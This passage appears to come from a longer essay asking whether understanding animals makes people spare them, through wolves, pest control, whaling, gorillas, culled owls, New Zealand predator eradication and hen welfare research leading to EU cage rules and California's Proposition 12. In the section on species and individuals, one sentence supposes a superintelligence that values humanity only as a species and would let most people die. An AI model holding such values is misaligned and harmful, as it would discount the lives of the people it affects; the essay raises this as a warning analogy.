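Leopold is probably the best example of understanding leading to concern. He had no fondness for wolves at first, but he later argued for returning them to Yellowstone. Much of his argument, though, was that wolves were useful because of their effects on deer and soil. He had also known a good deal about wolves for many years before he changed his mind. Stanley Young, who ran the government's predator control for much of this period, wrote about wolves with obvious admiration and kept defending the campaign against them.

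The Endangered Species Act of 1973 introduced protection, and by 1978 it covered wolves throughout the lower 48 states. In 1995 and 1996 the government released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone, where about a hundred now live. Ranchers nearby lost livestock, and for years a charity, Defenders of Wildlife, compensated them. Here people did give something up for an animal they had once tried to eliminate. Most voters who supported this had never studied wolves and had no livestock at risk.

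As wolves spread, the protection weakened. Congress removed it in Montana and Idaho in 2011, and both states now allow hunting. In December 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to end federal protection for grey wolves in most of the rest of the country and sent it to the Senate. The European Union also lowered the wolf's status from "strictly protected" to "protected" in 2025, which lets member countries allow more hunting. That December, the German government approved a bill to bring wolves under the country's hunting law. EU countries have until January 2027 to adapt their laws, although none has to loosen them.

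The European Commission had counted about 20,000 wolves in the EU and at least 65,500 farm animals killed by them each year. The loss is small for the continent (roughly 0.065 percent of its sheep) but large for some farmers. Biologists knew far more about wolves in 2025 than in 1973, but the changes that hurt the wolves were their larger numbers and the higher cost of the damage they did.

### Cheaper ways to live with animals

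People have also used what they know about animals to keep them out without killing them. Elephants are afraid of bees, which can sting them around the eyes and inside the trunk. The zoologist Lucy King found that most elephant families moved off within 80 seconds when she played them recorded buzzing. King, Lala and colleagues then tested beehive fences on ten small farms beside Tsavo East National Park in Kenya (*Beehive Fences as a Multidimensional Conflict-Mitigation Tool*, 2017). They hung hives every ten metres on a wire, so an elephant pushing the wire would shake the hives. Over three and a half years the fences kept out 80 percent of the elephants that approached, and the farmers sold 228 kilograms of honey. The fences only work while bees live in the hives, and many hives empty in a drought.

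Guard dogs are a much older method. In *Good Dog!*, van Bommel and Johnson (2012) surveyed 150 Australian livestock producers who used them. About two thirds said predator attacks had stopped, and most of the others said attacks had declined. The dogs typically paid for themselves within one to three years. The survey relied on farmers' own reports and had no comparison group, and farmers who had given up on dogs were less likely to be included.

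Beavers build dams where they hear and feel running water, so a pipe that quietly draws water from the middle of a pond can lower it without the beavers blocking the flow. Boyles and Savitzky (2008) followed 33 of these devices at 14 places in Virginia where beavers had repeatedly damaged roads. The beavers kept their ponds, at a lower level, and the state's transport department saved more than $8 for each dollar it spent on the devices, compared with trapping and repairs.

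Contraception may do something similar for rats. ContraPest, which American regulators approved in 2016, is a sweet, fatty liquid that rats like to drink and reduces the fertility of both sexes. In a trial by Witmer and colleagues (2017), captive wild rats that had drunk it for about two weeks at first produced no litters, while untreated rats bred normally. Results in cities are harder to judge because untreated rats can move in from nearby. In 2024 New York's city council passed a law ordering a trial. It named the law after Flaco, an owl that had escaped from the Central Park zoo and had rat poison in its body when it died. Concern for the owl motivated the law at least as much as concern for rats did.

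### Rules about how to kill

Some recent guidelines do ask people to consider the pest itself. *International Consensus Principles for Ethical Wildlife Control* (Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues, 2017) sets out seven principles that a panel of 20 experts agreed on at a workshop in Vancouver. Under these principles, people should first ask whether changing their own behaviour would solve the problem. If they still want to control the animals, they should have evidence of serious harm and an achievable goal, and should use the method that causes the least suffering to the fewest animals. The panel also said that calling an animal a "pest" is not a sufficient reason to kill it. The principles are not binding, and the need to write them suggests that most pest control did not already meet them.

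Britain has gone further with glue traps, sticky boards that hold a mouse or rat until it dies or someone kills it. Exterminators lay them along walls because mice prefer to run there. Wales banned their use in October 2023. Since July 2024, it has been an offence in England for anyone but a licensed professional pest controller to set one. The Scottish Parliament voted for a ban in 2024. These laws are evidence of some concern for animals that few people like, since they take away a cheap and effective tool. But snap traps and anticoagulant poisons remain legal, so people give up little, and mice in English homes are not much safer than before.

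### The weevils of Saint-Julien

In 1587 the winegrowers of Saint-Julien, in the Alpine duchy of Savoy, took a swarm of green weevils to a church court for eating their vines. E. P. Evans tells the story in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals* (1906). The court appointed a lawyer for the insects, who argued that God had created animals before people and had given them the plants to eat. While the case continued, the villagers met in the square and offered the weevils a piece of land outside the town. They described its trees and plants, and kept only a right of way, the use of some mines, and permission to shelter there in wartime. The weevils' lawyer rejected the offer, saying the land was too barren. The court sent experts to inspect it, but nobody knows what the court decided because rats or insects destroyed the last page of the record.

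The villagers were willing to give up land for the weevils but knew almost nothing about them. They probably would not have made the offer if they had understood that the insects lived on vines and could not accept it. Their reasons were religious. They thought the insects had some claim under God's law, and they may also have feared that the plague was a punishment, in which case the offer was partly for their own benefit. Either way, people can offer an accommodation to a creature they do not understand.

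### Which hypothesis the cases favour

These histories fit best with the view that understanding is a neutral tool. People used rats' caution, goats' sociability and the screwworm's single mating to kill them more effectively, and those who knew the most about the animals often designed the methods. Similar knowledge about elephants and beavers made it easier to leave them alone. Where people accepted real losses to spare a pest, as with wolves after 1973, much of the support came from people who had never studied the animal. This suggests that concern has other sources, although Leopold is the main exception.

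However, this evidence is weaker than it looks because it reveals little about how much anyone cared. In the model from the previous section, a person who kills an animal to save money shows only that their concern was below a certain level. Suppose that a typical building in the 1940s held ten rats. A town that chose poison over proofing to save $69 per building then valued sparing each rat at less than about $7. It would have made the same choice whether it valued sparing a rat at $5 or at nothing. Because pests do a lot of damage, people could become noticeably more concerned about them and still kill them.

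No one measured the exterminators' attitudes before and after they learned their trade. Richter or Bailey may have come to care more about the animals they studied, but not enough to change what they did. People also already considered all these animals pests when the research began, which could have prevented an increase in concern that would appear with animals they had no conflict with.

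## Case histories of conservation

Any effect of understanding should be easier to see with whales and mountain gorillas than with pests. People once killed both, learned a great deal about them and now protect them, so they are probably the best cases for an optimist. But financial incentives also changed as people learned more, because whaling became unprofitable in most of the world and gorilla tourism started to make money.

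### What the whalers' scientists knew

Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014), in *Emptying the oceans*, estimated that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999. About two million of those died in the Southern Hemisphere. The number of Antarctic blue whales fell from perhaps 239,000 before whaling to a few hundred by the early 1970s.

Scientists worked beside the whalers for much of this time. In the 1920s Britain set up the Discovery Investigations, a research programme on the whales of the Southern Ocean, and paid for it with a tax on whale oil. Its biologists cut up carcasses at whaling stations to learn what whales ate and how often they bred. They also shot numbered steel darts into living whales. When whalers later killed a marked whale and recovered the dart, the biologists learned where it had travelled.

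The historian Burnett explains in *The Sounding of the Whale* (2012) that whale biologists' research was meant to lay the foundations for "rational regulation" of the whaling industry. Some of the people behind it wanted to save whales. According to The New York Review of Books, the zoologist Sidney Harmer, who did most to bring scientists and whalers together, had studied how the industry destroyed the northern stocks. But the biologists came to depend on whalers for specimens and data. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution (2012), Burnett concludes that their science ended up as an obstacle to many conservation policies.

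The International Whaling Commission (IWC), founded shortly after the Second World War, was supposed to base its rules on science. Its treaty aimed to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. Even a well-run system of this kind would have kept whales alive mainly so that people could kill them later. For years the IWC set quotas in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil they yielded.

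The system was not well run, partly because another country's ships might kill any whale that one country spared. But a single owner might not have done much better. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark pointed out that whales are a poor investment because they breed slowly. If a stock grows by 5 percent a year and money in the bank earns 8 percent, an owner who cares only about profit may do best to kill nearly all the whales and bank the proceeds. The owner would need to understand whale breeding quite well to reach this conclusion.

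Rocha and colleagues calculated that the Soviet fleet killed 534,204 whales and did not report 178,811 of them to the IWC. Scientific reports made public after the Cold War revealed some of the true numbers. According to NOAA Fisheries, the American government's fisheries agency, the Soviet Union reported killing 11 North Pacific right whales but had killed 762. In 2012 only about 30 of these whales remained in the eastern North Pacific.

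### The songs

Roger Payne, the biologist in the best-known story about saving whales, wanted to help them before he knew much about them. In the mid-1960s he was studying how moths hear bats. According to WNYC Studios' *The Long Loneliness*, he decided to do something for whales at a time when most Americans thought of them as industrial commodities, if at all. Frank Watlington, a navy engineer in Bermuda, later gave him recordings of humpbacks.

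Payne and McVay (1971), in *Songs of Humpback Whales*, showed that humpbacks sing. A humpback makes a varied series of sounds lasting 7 to 30 minutes, then repeats it with considerable precision, sometimes for hours. Each whale keeps to its own version, and the themes always come in the same order.

Payne had already released the recordings as an LP in 1970. Bunk reports that its notes were in Japanese as well as English. Japan was then one of the two largest whaling nations. A campaigner played the songs to Congress in 1971, according to e-flux's *Minor Listening, Major Influence*, and in 1979 *National Geographic* issued excerpts on a flexible disc. The United States banned whaling and whale products by 1972, though little of its whaling industry remained by then.

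The songs probably made people care more about whales, but they taught listeners almost nothing about what whales want. Payne and McVay wrote that the function of the songs was unknown, and they didn't know the sex of any of the singers. The biologists who dissected whales for the industry knew far more about where a humpback would go next and what it would eat there. The record may have worked more like Batson's experiments, in which asking people to imagine another person's feelings increased their empathy without giving them any new facts about that person's needs.

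A few years earlier, the American neurophysiologist John Lilly had changed his mind about dolphins for reasons that were mostly wrong. In the 1950s he put electrodes into the brains of conscious monkeys. According to Burnett, Lilly, who had been doing this work for about eight years, wrote that the monkeys' pain and fear were so obvious to anyone who lived with them that they were hardly worth mentioning. He then turned to dolphins. He and his colleagues killed five in 1955, and three more died in his experiments of 1957 and 1958. When Lilly played back his tapes, he became convinced that the dolphins had been copying human speech and perhaps trying to communicate. He closed his dolphin laboratory in 1968 and later wrote that he no longer wanted to run a concentration camp for his friends.

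Lilly continued his experiments even though he knew the monkeys were in pain, and eventually stopped because of a doubtful theory about dolphin language. His claims damaged his scientific reputation but helped persuade the public that whales and dolphins had minds worth protecting.

Hearing whales sing did not have this effect on everyone. In 1975 the environmental group Greenpeace confronted a Soviet whaling ship in the Pacific and played Payne's recordings through a loudspeaker. Hundreds of crew members stood on deck and listened, a campaigner said in NPR's *Recordings That Made Waves* (2014). After a few seconds they went back to killing whales. Some of them may have been moved, but they had orders and a quota. The film of the encounter had more influence on people who watched it at home, whose jobs did not depend on whaling.

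### Why most whaling stopped

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. The vote came twelve years after the record of humpback songs, a long delay if the songs were the main cause. By then overhunting had mostly destroyed the industry. British and Dutch companies had left the Antarctic by the mid-1960s because there were too few whales, and Norwegian companies soon followed. Makers of margarine and soap could use cheap vegetable oils, and chemists had found substitutes for sperm whale oil in machinery. By 1966, before almost anyone had heard humpbacks sing, the IWC had also banned hunting them commercially because so few were left.

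*Did regulation save the whales?*, by the economists Schneider and Pearce (2005), suggests that economics, rather than the moratorium, saved the whales. In the model's terms, V, the gain from killing a whale, fell so far that very little concern was enough to spare one. The Revelator gives more credit to the campaigners and argues that appeals to the heart succeeded where scientific data had failed. In WNYC's *How Pop Music Helped Save the Whales*, the American studies professor George Lipsitz says that the Vietnam War and the assassination of Martin Luther King had made people question the idea of progress, and that whales became a symbol of that doubt.

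Economics can explain why most whaling had ended by 1982, but not why 25 countries voted to ban the rest. Many of them had joined the International Whaling Commission only recently and had never had much of a whaling industry, so they had little to lose from a ban, unlike the countries that still hunted whales. Japan at first objected to the moratorium, then dropped its objection to protect its fishing rights in American waters, which the United States had threatened to cut. Japan left the commission in 2019 and, like Norway, now hunts whales commercially.

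Since then humpbacks have recovered in much of their range, and most former whaling countries have not gone back to hunting them. This is some evidence of lasting concern. But few people in those countries want whale meat or oil, so they give up little by leaving whales alone.

### Decoding sperm whales

Researchers now hope to learn what whales are communicating. Sperm whales exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. Project CETI, a research group that records the whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica, uses machine learning to look for patterns in them. In 2024 Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from about 60 whales. They found that whales combine a set of rhythms and tempos, gradually stretch or shorten their codas to match one another, and sometimes add an extra click. This gives them many more distinct signals than biologists had thought. The study did not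 determine what the codas mean.

In 2025, the legal scholar César Rodríguez-Garavito and three colleagues, including CETI's founder, David Gruber, asked what the law should do if people understood whales' signals. They argued that whales' calls could be evidence of harm, such as from ship noise, which could help courts enforce existing wildlife laws and might eventually support new rights. Some of the people involved have also drawn up ethical guidelines, since anyone who can imitate a whale's signals could use them to lure or disturb it.

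One objection is that pain and fear matter whether or not an animal can report them, so a law that protected animals for having something like language would neglect quieter species. A translation also might not change much. When shipping fell sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the sea off eastern Canada became quieter, and Rosalind Rolland and colleagues reported in 2012 that right whales there had lower levels of stress hormones during that period. Ship owners have known since then that noise probably distresses whales, but most ships have not become quieter for the whales' sake. If a translated complaint led owners to accept slower or more expensive ships, that would be much better evidence that understanding leads to accommodation than the 1970 record was.

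### Mountain gorillas

Carl Akeley, like Aldo Leopold, went from killing animals to protecting them. Akeley was a taxidermist who went to the Belgian Congo in 1921 to collect mountain gorillas for the American Museum of Natural History, and his party killed five. He wrote that it took all his scientific enthusiasm not to feel like a murderer, and he then persuaded the king of Belgium to create a national park for gorillas in 1925. His change supports the view that understanding animals raises concern for them, because he had gone there to shoot them.

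The park did not stop farmers from clearing forest, or poachers from killing gorillas and catching them in snares set for antelope. By the 1980s there were fewer than 620 mountain gorillas, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The most recent complete figure is 1,063. UC Davis' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* breaks this down into 604 in the Virunga mountains, counted in 2015 and 2016, and at least 459 in and around Bwindi forest in Uganda, counted in 2018. At the end of September 2026 a Ugandan official said that early results from a new census showed further growth, though scientists were still analysing the samples, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

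The growth took far more work than leaving gorillas alone. Martha Robbins and colleagues compared two sets of Virunga gorillas between 1967 and 2008. Guards stayed all day with the gorillas that were used to people, and vets removed snares and treated their illnesses. Their numbers grew by 4.1 percent a year, while those of the other gorillas, which had ordinary park patrols, fell by 0.7 percent a year. The researchers thought medical care could explain up to 40 percent of the difference and better protection from poachers most of the rest. Guarding and treating gorillas this way depends on close knowledge of individual animals.

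Tourists pay for much of gorilla conservation. A permit to spend an hour with gorillas costs $800 in Uganda and $1,500 in Rwanda. The Observer's *Gorilla tourism quietly rebuilding communities around Bwindi* (2026) reports that Uganda's two gorilla parks earned 162.5 billion shillings in the 2025/26 financial year, including 110 billion from gorilla tourism. In the year to June 2025, the wildlife authority passed 2.97 billion shillings to nearby communities, about 2 percent of what the parks earned that year. Residents also gain from jobs as porters and hotel staff. But the Batwa, who gave up the most, had lived in and used Bwindi forest until the government evicted them when it created the national park in 1991.

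The tourists' willingness to pay is a kind of concern, or at least admiration, and it may owe something to the researchers who made gorillas famous. Dian Fossey, the best known of them, disliked gorilla tourism. She had reason to worry, because gorillas catch human diseases. Visitors are supposed to keep their distance, but an assessment based on 250 respondents found that parks don't enforce the rules well enough, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). The gorillas also need more room than they have, since their numbers are increasing and their forest isn't growing. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out of gorillas’ habitat* (2026) describes residents planting trees for firewood and medicine outside Bwindi, so that they have less reason to cut the forest.

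Grauer's gorillas, which belong to the same species as mountain gorillas and live in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, have done much worse. Senckenberg estimates that their numbers fell by about 60 percent in roughly 20 years, leaving fewer than 7,000. Scientists have studied them less than mountain gorillas, but well enough to know what they eat and what kills them. Tourists were visiting them at Kahuzi-Biega by the 1970s. Then war stopped the visits, and the number of gorillas in the highland part of the park fell from about 250 in 1996 to about 130 in 2000. They declined because guards lost control of the forest and hungry people and armed groups moved in, not because people understood gorillas any less.

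War makes this an imperfect comparison, since people fighting for their lives may care about gorillas but be unable to help them. Gorilla numbers have stayed roughly stable in two areas of the region, including a reserve that local communities manage. Still, the difference in how the two kinds of gorilla have fared seems to depend more on peace, guards and income than on how well people understand the animals.

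### Shooting owls to save owls

Conservationists also kill animals they understand well and have nothing against, such as the barred owl. The species comes from eastern North America and spread to the Pacific coast during the twentieth century. It is larger than the northern spotted owl, eats a wider range of prey, and drives the spotted owl out of old forests that logging had already reduced.

In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan that allows trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. Biologists know that barred owls defend their territory, so a shooter plays a recorded call and waits for the resident owl to come and chase off the intruder.

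The plan followed an experiment by David Wiens and colleagues, published in 2021, in which researchers removed 2,485 barred owls. Spotted owls declined by 0.2 percent a year in the areas where researchers removed barred owls, compared with 12.1 percent a year in similar areas where they did not. Before the work started, the agency had hired an ethicist to discuss the killing with interested groups, so people did consider the barred owls' interests.

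Animal welfare groups object to killing so many owls for their natural behavior, and doubt that the shooting could ever stop, since more owls would move in. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan. Logging groups were among the plan's supporters, because cancelling it could have complicated timber sales on federal land. The plan was still in force going into 2026, although officials had withdrawn some grants for it in California and opponents were challenging it in court.

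### Predator Free 2050

New Zealand's birds evolved without land mammals that hunted them, and many nest on the ground or cannot fly. In 2016 the government set out to eradicate possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three kinds of rat from the whole country by 2050. The Department of Conservation's latest strategy, *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), added feral cats to the list in March.

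The department already keeps predator numbers down on more than 1.8 million hectares. In Fiordland, chick survival for one kind of kiwi has risen from zero to 60 percent. Rangers can also plan ahead because they know how forests and predators interact. In some years beech trees drop enormous quantities of seed, which feeds rats, and stoats multiply by eating the rats. This happened in 2026, and the New Zealand Government's *Boost for predator control to protect endangered wildlife* (2026) announced an extra $14.1 million for traps and for 1080, a poison that aircraft drop over the forest. The department planned to control predators on a million hectares in 2026/27, its largest programme so far.

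Towns are harder because aircraft can't scatter poison over houses. Russell may be the first town on the mainland to get rid of its pests, according to the Department of Conservation's *Landowner support key to Predator Free Russell success* (2026). The project has 7,500 traps and 10,500 bait stations on the surrounding peninsula, and about 1,000 hectares there have no rats. An adviser said the team had to understand what motivates the landowners. Some want kiwi in the garden and others want rats to stop chewing their wiring. About 98 percent of landowners support the project.

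Nationally, 79 percent of people surveyed for Predator Free NZ's *Awareness and perceptions of Predator Free 2050 research 2026* (2026) supported the goal, although only 42 percent had heard of it before.

The decision about cats shows that understanding an animal may have little to do with how people treat it. New Zealanders know cats as well as people know any animal, and many live with one. The strategy separates companion cats from stray and feral cats, although all are the same species and have the same capacity for pain. Owners take their pets to the vet, but the conservation minister called feral cats "stone cold killers" when he announced the change (RNZ, 2025). SPCA New Zealand, the country's main animal welfare charity, supports protecting native wildlife but wants more money for humane methods, because it believes that how animals die matters even in pest control.

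### Species and individuals

These programmes are consistent if their purpose is to protect species. A spotted owl matters more than a barred owl because there are so few spotted owls, not because it suffers more when it dies. The model can include this with one more term:

V + λW + σS

As before, W is the animals' welfare and λ is how much the agent cares about it. S is the survival of a species, and σ is how much the agent values that. An agent with a high σ and λ = 0 would spend a fortune on the last hundred birds of a rare species, then lose interest in individual birds once the species was plentiful. It would kill any number of common animals to help the rare ones. Real conservationists usually care about suffering too, but much of what they do would look the same if they didn't.

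Conservation is therefore weaker evidence of accommodation than it seems. An owl wants to eat, breed and avoid being shot, but has no view about whether its species survives. This distinction could matter for people, because a superintelligence that valued humanity only as a species might keep a few thousand people alive and not object to losing the rest.

In 2018, Arian Wallach, Marc Bekoff and colleagues argued for "compassionate conservation", which has four principles: first do no harm, individuals matter, include all wildlife whether native or not, and aim for peaceful coexistence. They object to treating an animal as disposable because humans introduced its species. They also argue that killing can become a habit that stops people from looking for alternatives. On Middle Island in Australia, for example, people used guard dogs to protect a colony of little penguins that foxes had nearly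 wiped out, and the penguins recovered.

Matt Hayward and colleagues replied in 2019 that these principles would often cause more harm than they prevented. Rats on an island eat chicks alive, so someone who refuses to kill a few thousand rats accepts the deaths of many more birds, year after year, and perhaps the species' extinction. Guard dogs can protect one small colony, but nobody can post them throughout Fiordland.

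The reply is strong where killing can solve the problem permanently, as it can on an island. It is weaker where the killing has to continue indefinitely, as may be true of barred owls, because the deaths keep adding up. Both sides know roughly the same facts about owls and rats, but they disagree about how much an individual animal matters. More research on animals probably won't settle that disagreement.

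### Changing attitudes

Surveys can measure how people feel about animals separately from what they would give up to protect them. In 1978 the social ecologist Stephen Kellert asked a large sample of Americans how much they liked various animals. Kelly George and colleagues repeated the questions in 2014 and published the results in 2016. Opinions of most of the 26 species changed little, but people became fonder of several that earlier generations feared or despised, including bats, sharks and vultures. The share who liked wolves rose by 42 percent, and the share who liked coyotes by 47 percent.

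Americans had also seen many more wildlife documentaries by 2014, so this fits the view that learning about animals makes people care about them. But two surveys 36 years apart can't show what caused the change, and people can tell a researcher they like wolves without giving up anything for them.

Michael Manfredo and colleagues looked for causes of people's attitudes to wildlife by comparing American states. In their 2018 survey of more than 43,000 people, 35 percent were "mutualists", who see wild animals as something like members of their community, with rights of their own, and 28 percent held the more traditional view that wildlife exists mainly for human use. States with higher incomes, more education and more city dwellers tended to have more mutualists, and in the western states mutualist values had spread since 2004.

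The researchers' explanation is that city dwellers with enough money no longer encounter wild animals as food or as a threat to their livestock. They see these animals on screens or compare them with their pets, so they are more inclined to think of them as having human thoughts and feelings. If this is right, wealth not only helps people afford to be kind to animals but also raises λ, mostly over generations, as children grow up with different experiences from their parents.

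Comparisons between states can't prove this, since rich urban states differ from poor rural ones in many other ways, and education might increase people's knowledge of animals as well as their income. But the people whose concern has grown most don't seem to understand wild animals best. A rancher can usually predict a coyote's behavior better than an office worker in Denver can. In Kellert's original research, people who opposed hunting did rather poorly on a test of knowledge about animals, while birdwatchers did well.

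## Studies of what farm animals want and how farms responded

The treatment of farm animals is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people accommodate what animals want once they understand it. Since the early 1970s, scientists have measured what hens, pigs and cows want and how strongly they want it. Farmers, government ministers and shoppers could all learn the results, and together they controlled nearly everything in the animals' lives.

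People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and about nine in ten of them are chickens. Governments record farmed fish by weight, so Alison Mood and colleagues divided the tonnage by each species' typical weight and estimated that farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. Scientists know much less about what fish want than about what hens want.

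### Asking hens

In her 1964 book *Animal Machines*, Ruth Harrison told the British public how intensive farms kept their animals. The government asked a committee under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell to investigate. In its 1965 report, quoted in Brooke's *Fifty years of the Five Freedoms* (2015), the committee said every animal should have the freedom to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom itself and stretch its limbs. A hen in a battery cage, a small wire cage with little besides food and water, could not spread her wings.

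The committee admitted that it was guessing about much of what the animals wanted. One member, W. H. Thorpe, who studied animal behaviour, suggested that scientists could "ask" them. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) retells his example of wild buffalo that spent time in pens before their release in Nairobi National Park. At nightfall the buffalo kept trying to get back into the pens. Thorpe thought their choice was informative because they had lived in both places.

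The first such test on a farm welfare question contradicted the committee's advice. The committee had recommended replacing the thin "chicken wire" floors in cages with a heavier mesh, because its members thought hens couldn't grip the wire. In 1973 Hughes and Black put hens in cages with a different floor in each half and recorded where they spent their time. The hens had no strong preferences, but on the whole they favoured the chicken wire. Like the villagers who offered barren land to the weevils, the committee was willing to make someone pay for an accommodation that the animals didn't want.

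The Oxford zoologist Marian Dawkins then compared whole environments in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?* (1977). Hens that could move freely between a battery cage and a large pen showed no preference. But when hens had to choose between a cage and an outdoor run in a T-shaped maze, then stay there for five minutes, they tended to choose the run. Hens that had always lived in cages chose the cage until they had spent a few minutes outside.

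### What a hen will pay

An animal may prefer one option and hardly mind getting the other, so Dawkins tested how much hens cared by making them give something up. In one experiment, they had to choose between a cage with food and a cage with litter, loose material in which hens scratch and dustbathe. She repeated the choice after the hens had gone without food for different lengths of time. After three hours without food, they wanted litter about as much as food. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, also found that hens would enter a cage with litter on the floor even if it was so small that they could hardly turn around.

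Economists have a measure for this, which Dawkins borrowed:

elasticity = percentage change in the amount taken ÷ percentage change in price

For a hen, effort takes the place of price. If a door to litter becomes 10 percent harder to push and her visits fall by only 1 percent, the elasticity is −0.1, and litter is something like a necessity. If her visits fall by 20 percent, the elasticity is −2, and litter is a luxury. Matthews and Ladewig tried this with pigs, which had to press a plate with their noses. When food took 30 presses instead of one, the pigs pressed more and ate about as much as before. When the reward was contact with another pig, they did not press enough to get as much contact as before.

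Experiments with weighted doors use the same idea. In *Pekin ducks are motivated to lay in their preferred nest substrate*, each duck could walk freely into a nest with the material ducks liked least, but had to push through a door to reach a nest with the material they liked most. Every four nights the researchers added weight equal to 20 percent of the duck's own, up to 120 percent. A duck failed at a weight if it stayed out on three of the four nights. The heaviest door a duck will push is a rough measure of how much it wants the nest.

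In 1988, Ian Duncan and Barry Hughes used a push-door to measure how much hens wanted a nest box. Cooper and Appleby, in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens* (2003), trained twelve hens to open a locked door and compared how hard they worked for a nest and for food. Forty minutes before laying, a hen worked about as hard to reach a nest as she did to get back to her home pen and its food after four hours away. Twenty minutes before laying, she worked harder still. A barren cage has no nest, so almost every day a hen kept in one wants a nest and cannot reach one.

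These methods can mislead. Fraser and Matthews describe hens that keep entering "trap-nests", which hold them for hours without food or water. The hens probably do this because they don't foresee the result. Preferences also change with circumstances. Pigs like straw for rooting, and they like lying on it when the room is cold but not when it is warm.

Later work, however, is evidence that hens don't choose at random. In *The Gordon Memorial Lecture*, Nicol (2023) describes experiments in which hens usually picked the same environment in at least five of six trials. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they generally preferred A to C. In another experiment, hens with broken breastbones preferred a place where they had previously received a painkiller, while uninjured hens did not.

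### From barren cages to enriched ones

The British government answered the Brambell report before any of these experiments were done. According to Hansard (1966), the record of Parliament, the agriculture minister said that research had to come before comprehensive legal standards, since better knowledge might soon show the standards to be wrong. He also said the government could not commit to paying for the research. In place of comprehensive standards he promised voluntary codes, although a farmer's failure to follow one could count as evidence in a prosecution for cruelty.

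Brambell (1967), in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, called the demand for scientific proof of suffering "absolute nonsense". He pointed out that parents don't measure a child's suffering before they act, and that people judge an animal's suffering in much the same way. He still wanted more research, because it would make those judgements more reliable.

The law changed slowly after this research. The European Union adopted a ban on barren cages in 1999 and gave farmers until 2012 to comply. The deadline came 35 years after Dawkins compared cages with outdoor runs, and 24 years after Duncan and Hughes measured hens' efforts to reach a nest. A commercial hen usually lives for about a year and a half, so roughly 16 generations of laying flocks passed between the nest experiment and the deadline.

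The law still allowed "enriched" cages, which hold groups of hens and give each one 750 square centimetres, about a fifth more than a sheet of A4 paper. Their perches, nest box and scratching area closely match what hens had chosen in tests. Nicol notes that these cages keep the economic advantages of the old ones. Farmers gave hens what they wanted only if it fitted in a cage, and a scratching mat is a poor substitute for the litter that Dawkins's hens had squeezed into tiny cages to reach.

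Some of the hesitation about going further had a basis in the hens' welfare. In cage-free barns, hens can fly into perches, and a bird that pecks others can reach far more of them. One survey found broken breastbones in 36 percent of hens in enriched cages and more than 80 percent of those in multi-tier barns. But farmers have learned to manage these barns better. According to Nicol, a more recent analysis of 49 studies found fewer fractures in multi-tier barns than in many enriched cages.

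In 2018 campaigners began a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the European Commission must answer, to end cages for hens, sows, rabbits and several other animals. About 1.4 million people signed. In June 2021 the Commission said it would propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it did not, and the organisers sued. The General Court of the European Union's *European citizens’ initiative ‘End the Cage Age’* (2026) reports that the court ruled on 25 November 2026 that the Commission had broken the law by failing to set a new timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the Commission could still drop the ban, because it needs a timetable only while it intends to act. The institute worries that the ruling will make the Commission less willing to promise anything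 by a set date.

Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reports that in its July 2026 livestock strategy, the Commission promised new rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and for pigs by July 2027, but left out ducks and rabbits. *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* (Harvey, 2026) reported in November on a draft of the rules for hens. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), farms that already use cages would have 12 years to convert, so the last cages might remain until 2040. The Commission expects to present the proposal on 9 December, and it could still change. In 2025 enriched cages held 135.2 million hens, 34.5 percent of the EU's flock.

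According to the draft, the changes would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. About a third of that would pay for ending the killing of day-old male chicks, which don't lay eggs. If a hen lays 300 eggs a year, the remaining 0.2 cents per egg comes to 60 cents per hen per year. If the estimate is an average over all eggs, including those from hens already outside cages, the cost per caged hen is nearer €1.75 a year. The EU has yet to require this spending, decades after scientists measured how strongly hens wanted to leave a cage.

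That doesn't mean Europeans value a hen's year at less than €1.75. Farmers would have to pay for new barns up front, and shoppers who would gladly pay half a percent more may never be asked. Farmers also fear cheaper imported eggs, with some reason. Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026) found that about nine in ten eggs and egg products imported into the EU come from caged hens. Brambell's committee raised the same problem in 1965 and asked for measures against imports, and the new draft reportedly includes some.

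### Proposition 12

American farmers and politicians could read the same research, but no federal law sets a minimum amount of space for each hen. Much of the change has come from state ballot measures and companies' promises.

In 2018, 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. Proposition 12 bans shops from selling eggs, pork or veal if the hen, breeding pig or calf lived in a space too small for it to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. These requirements are close to Brambell's list from 1965. Because the law covers sales, it also applies to farmers in other states, who supply nearly all of California's pork.

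Pork producers argued that this let one state regulate farming in the others, which they said the Constitution forbids. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the type of pork chops California merchants may sell is not among the issues the Constitution addresses. The case was about the powers of states, so the Court did not have to decide how much a sow's comfort matters.

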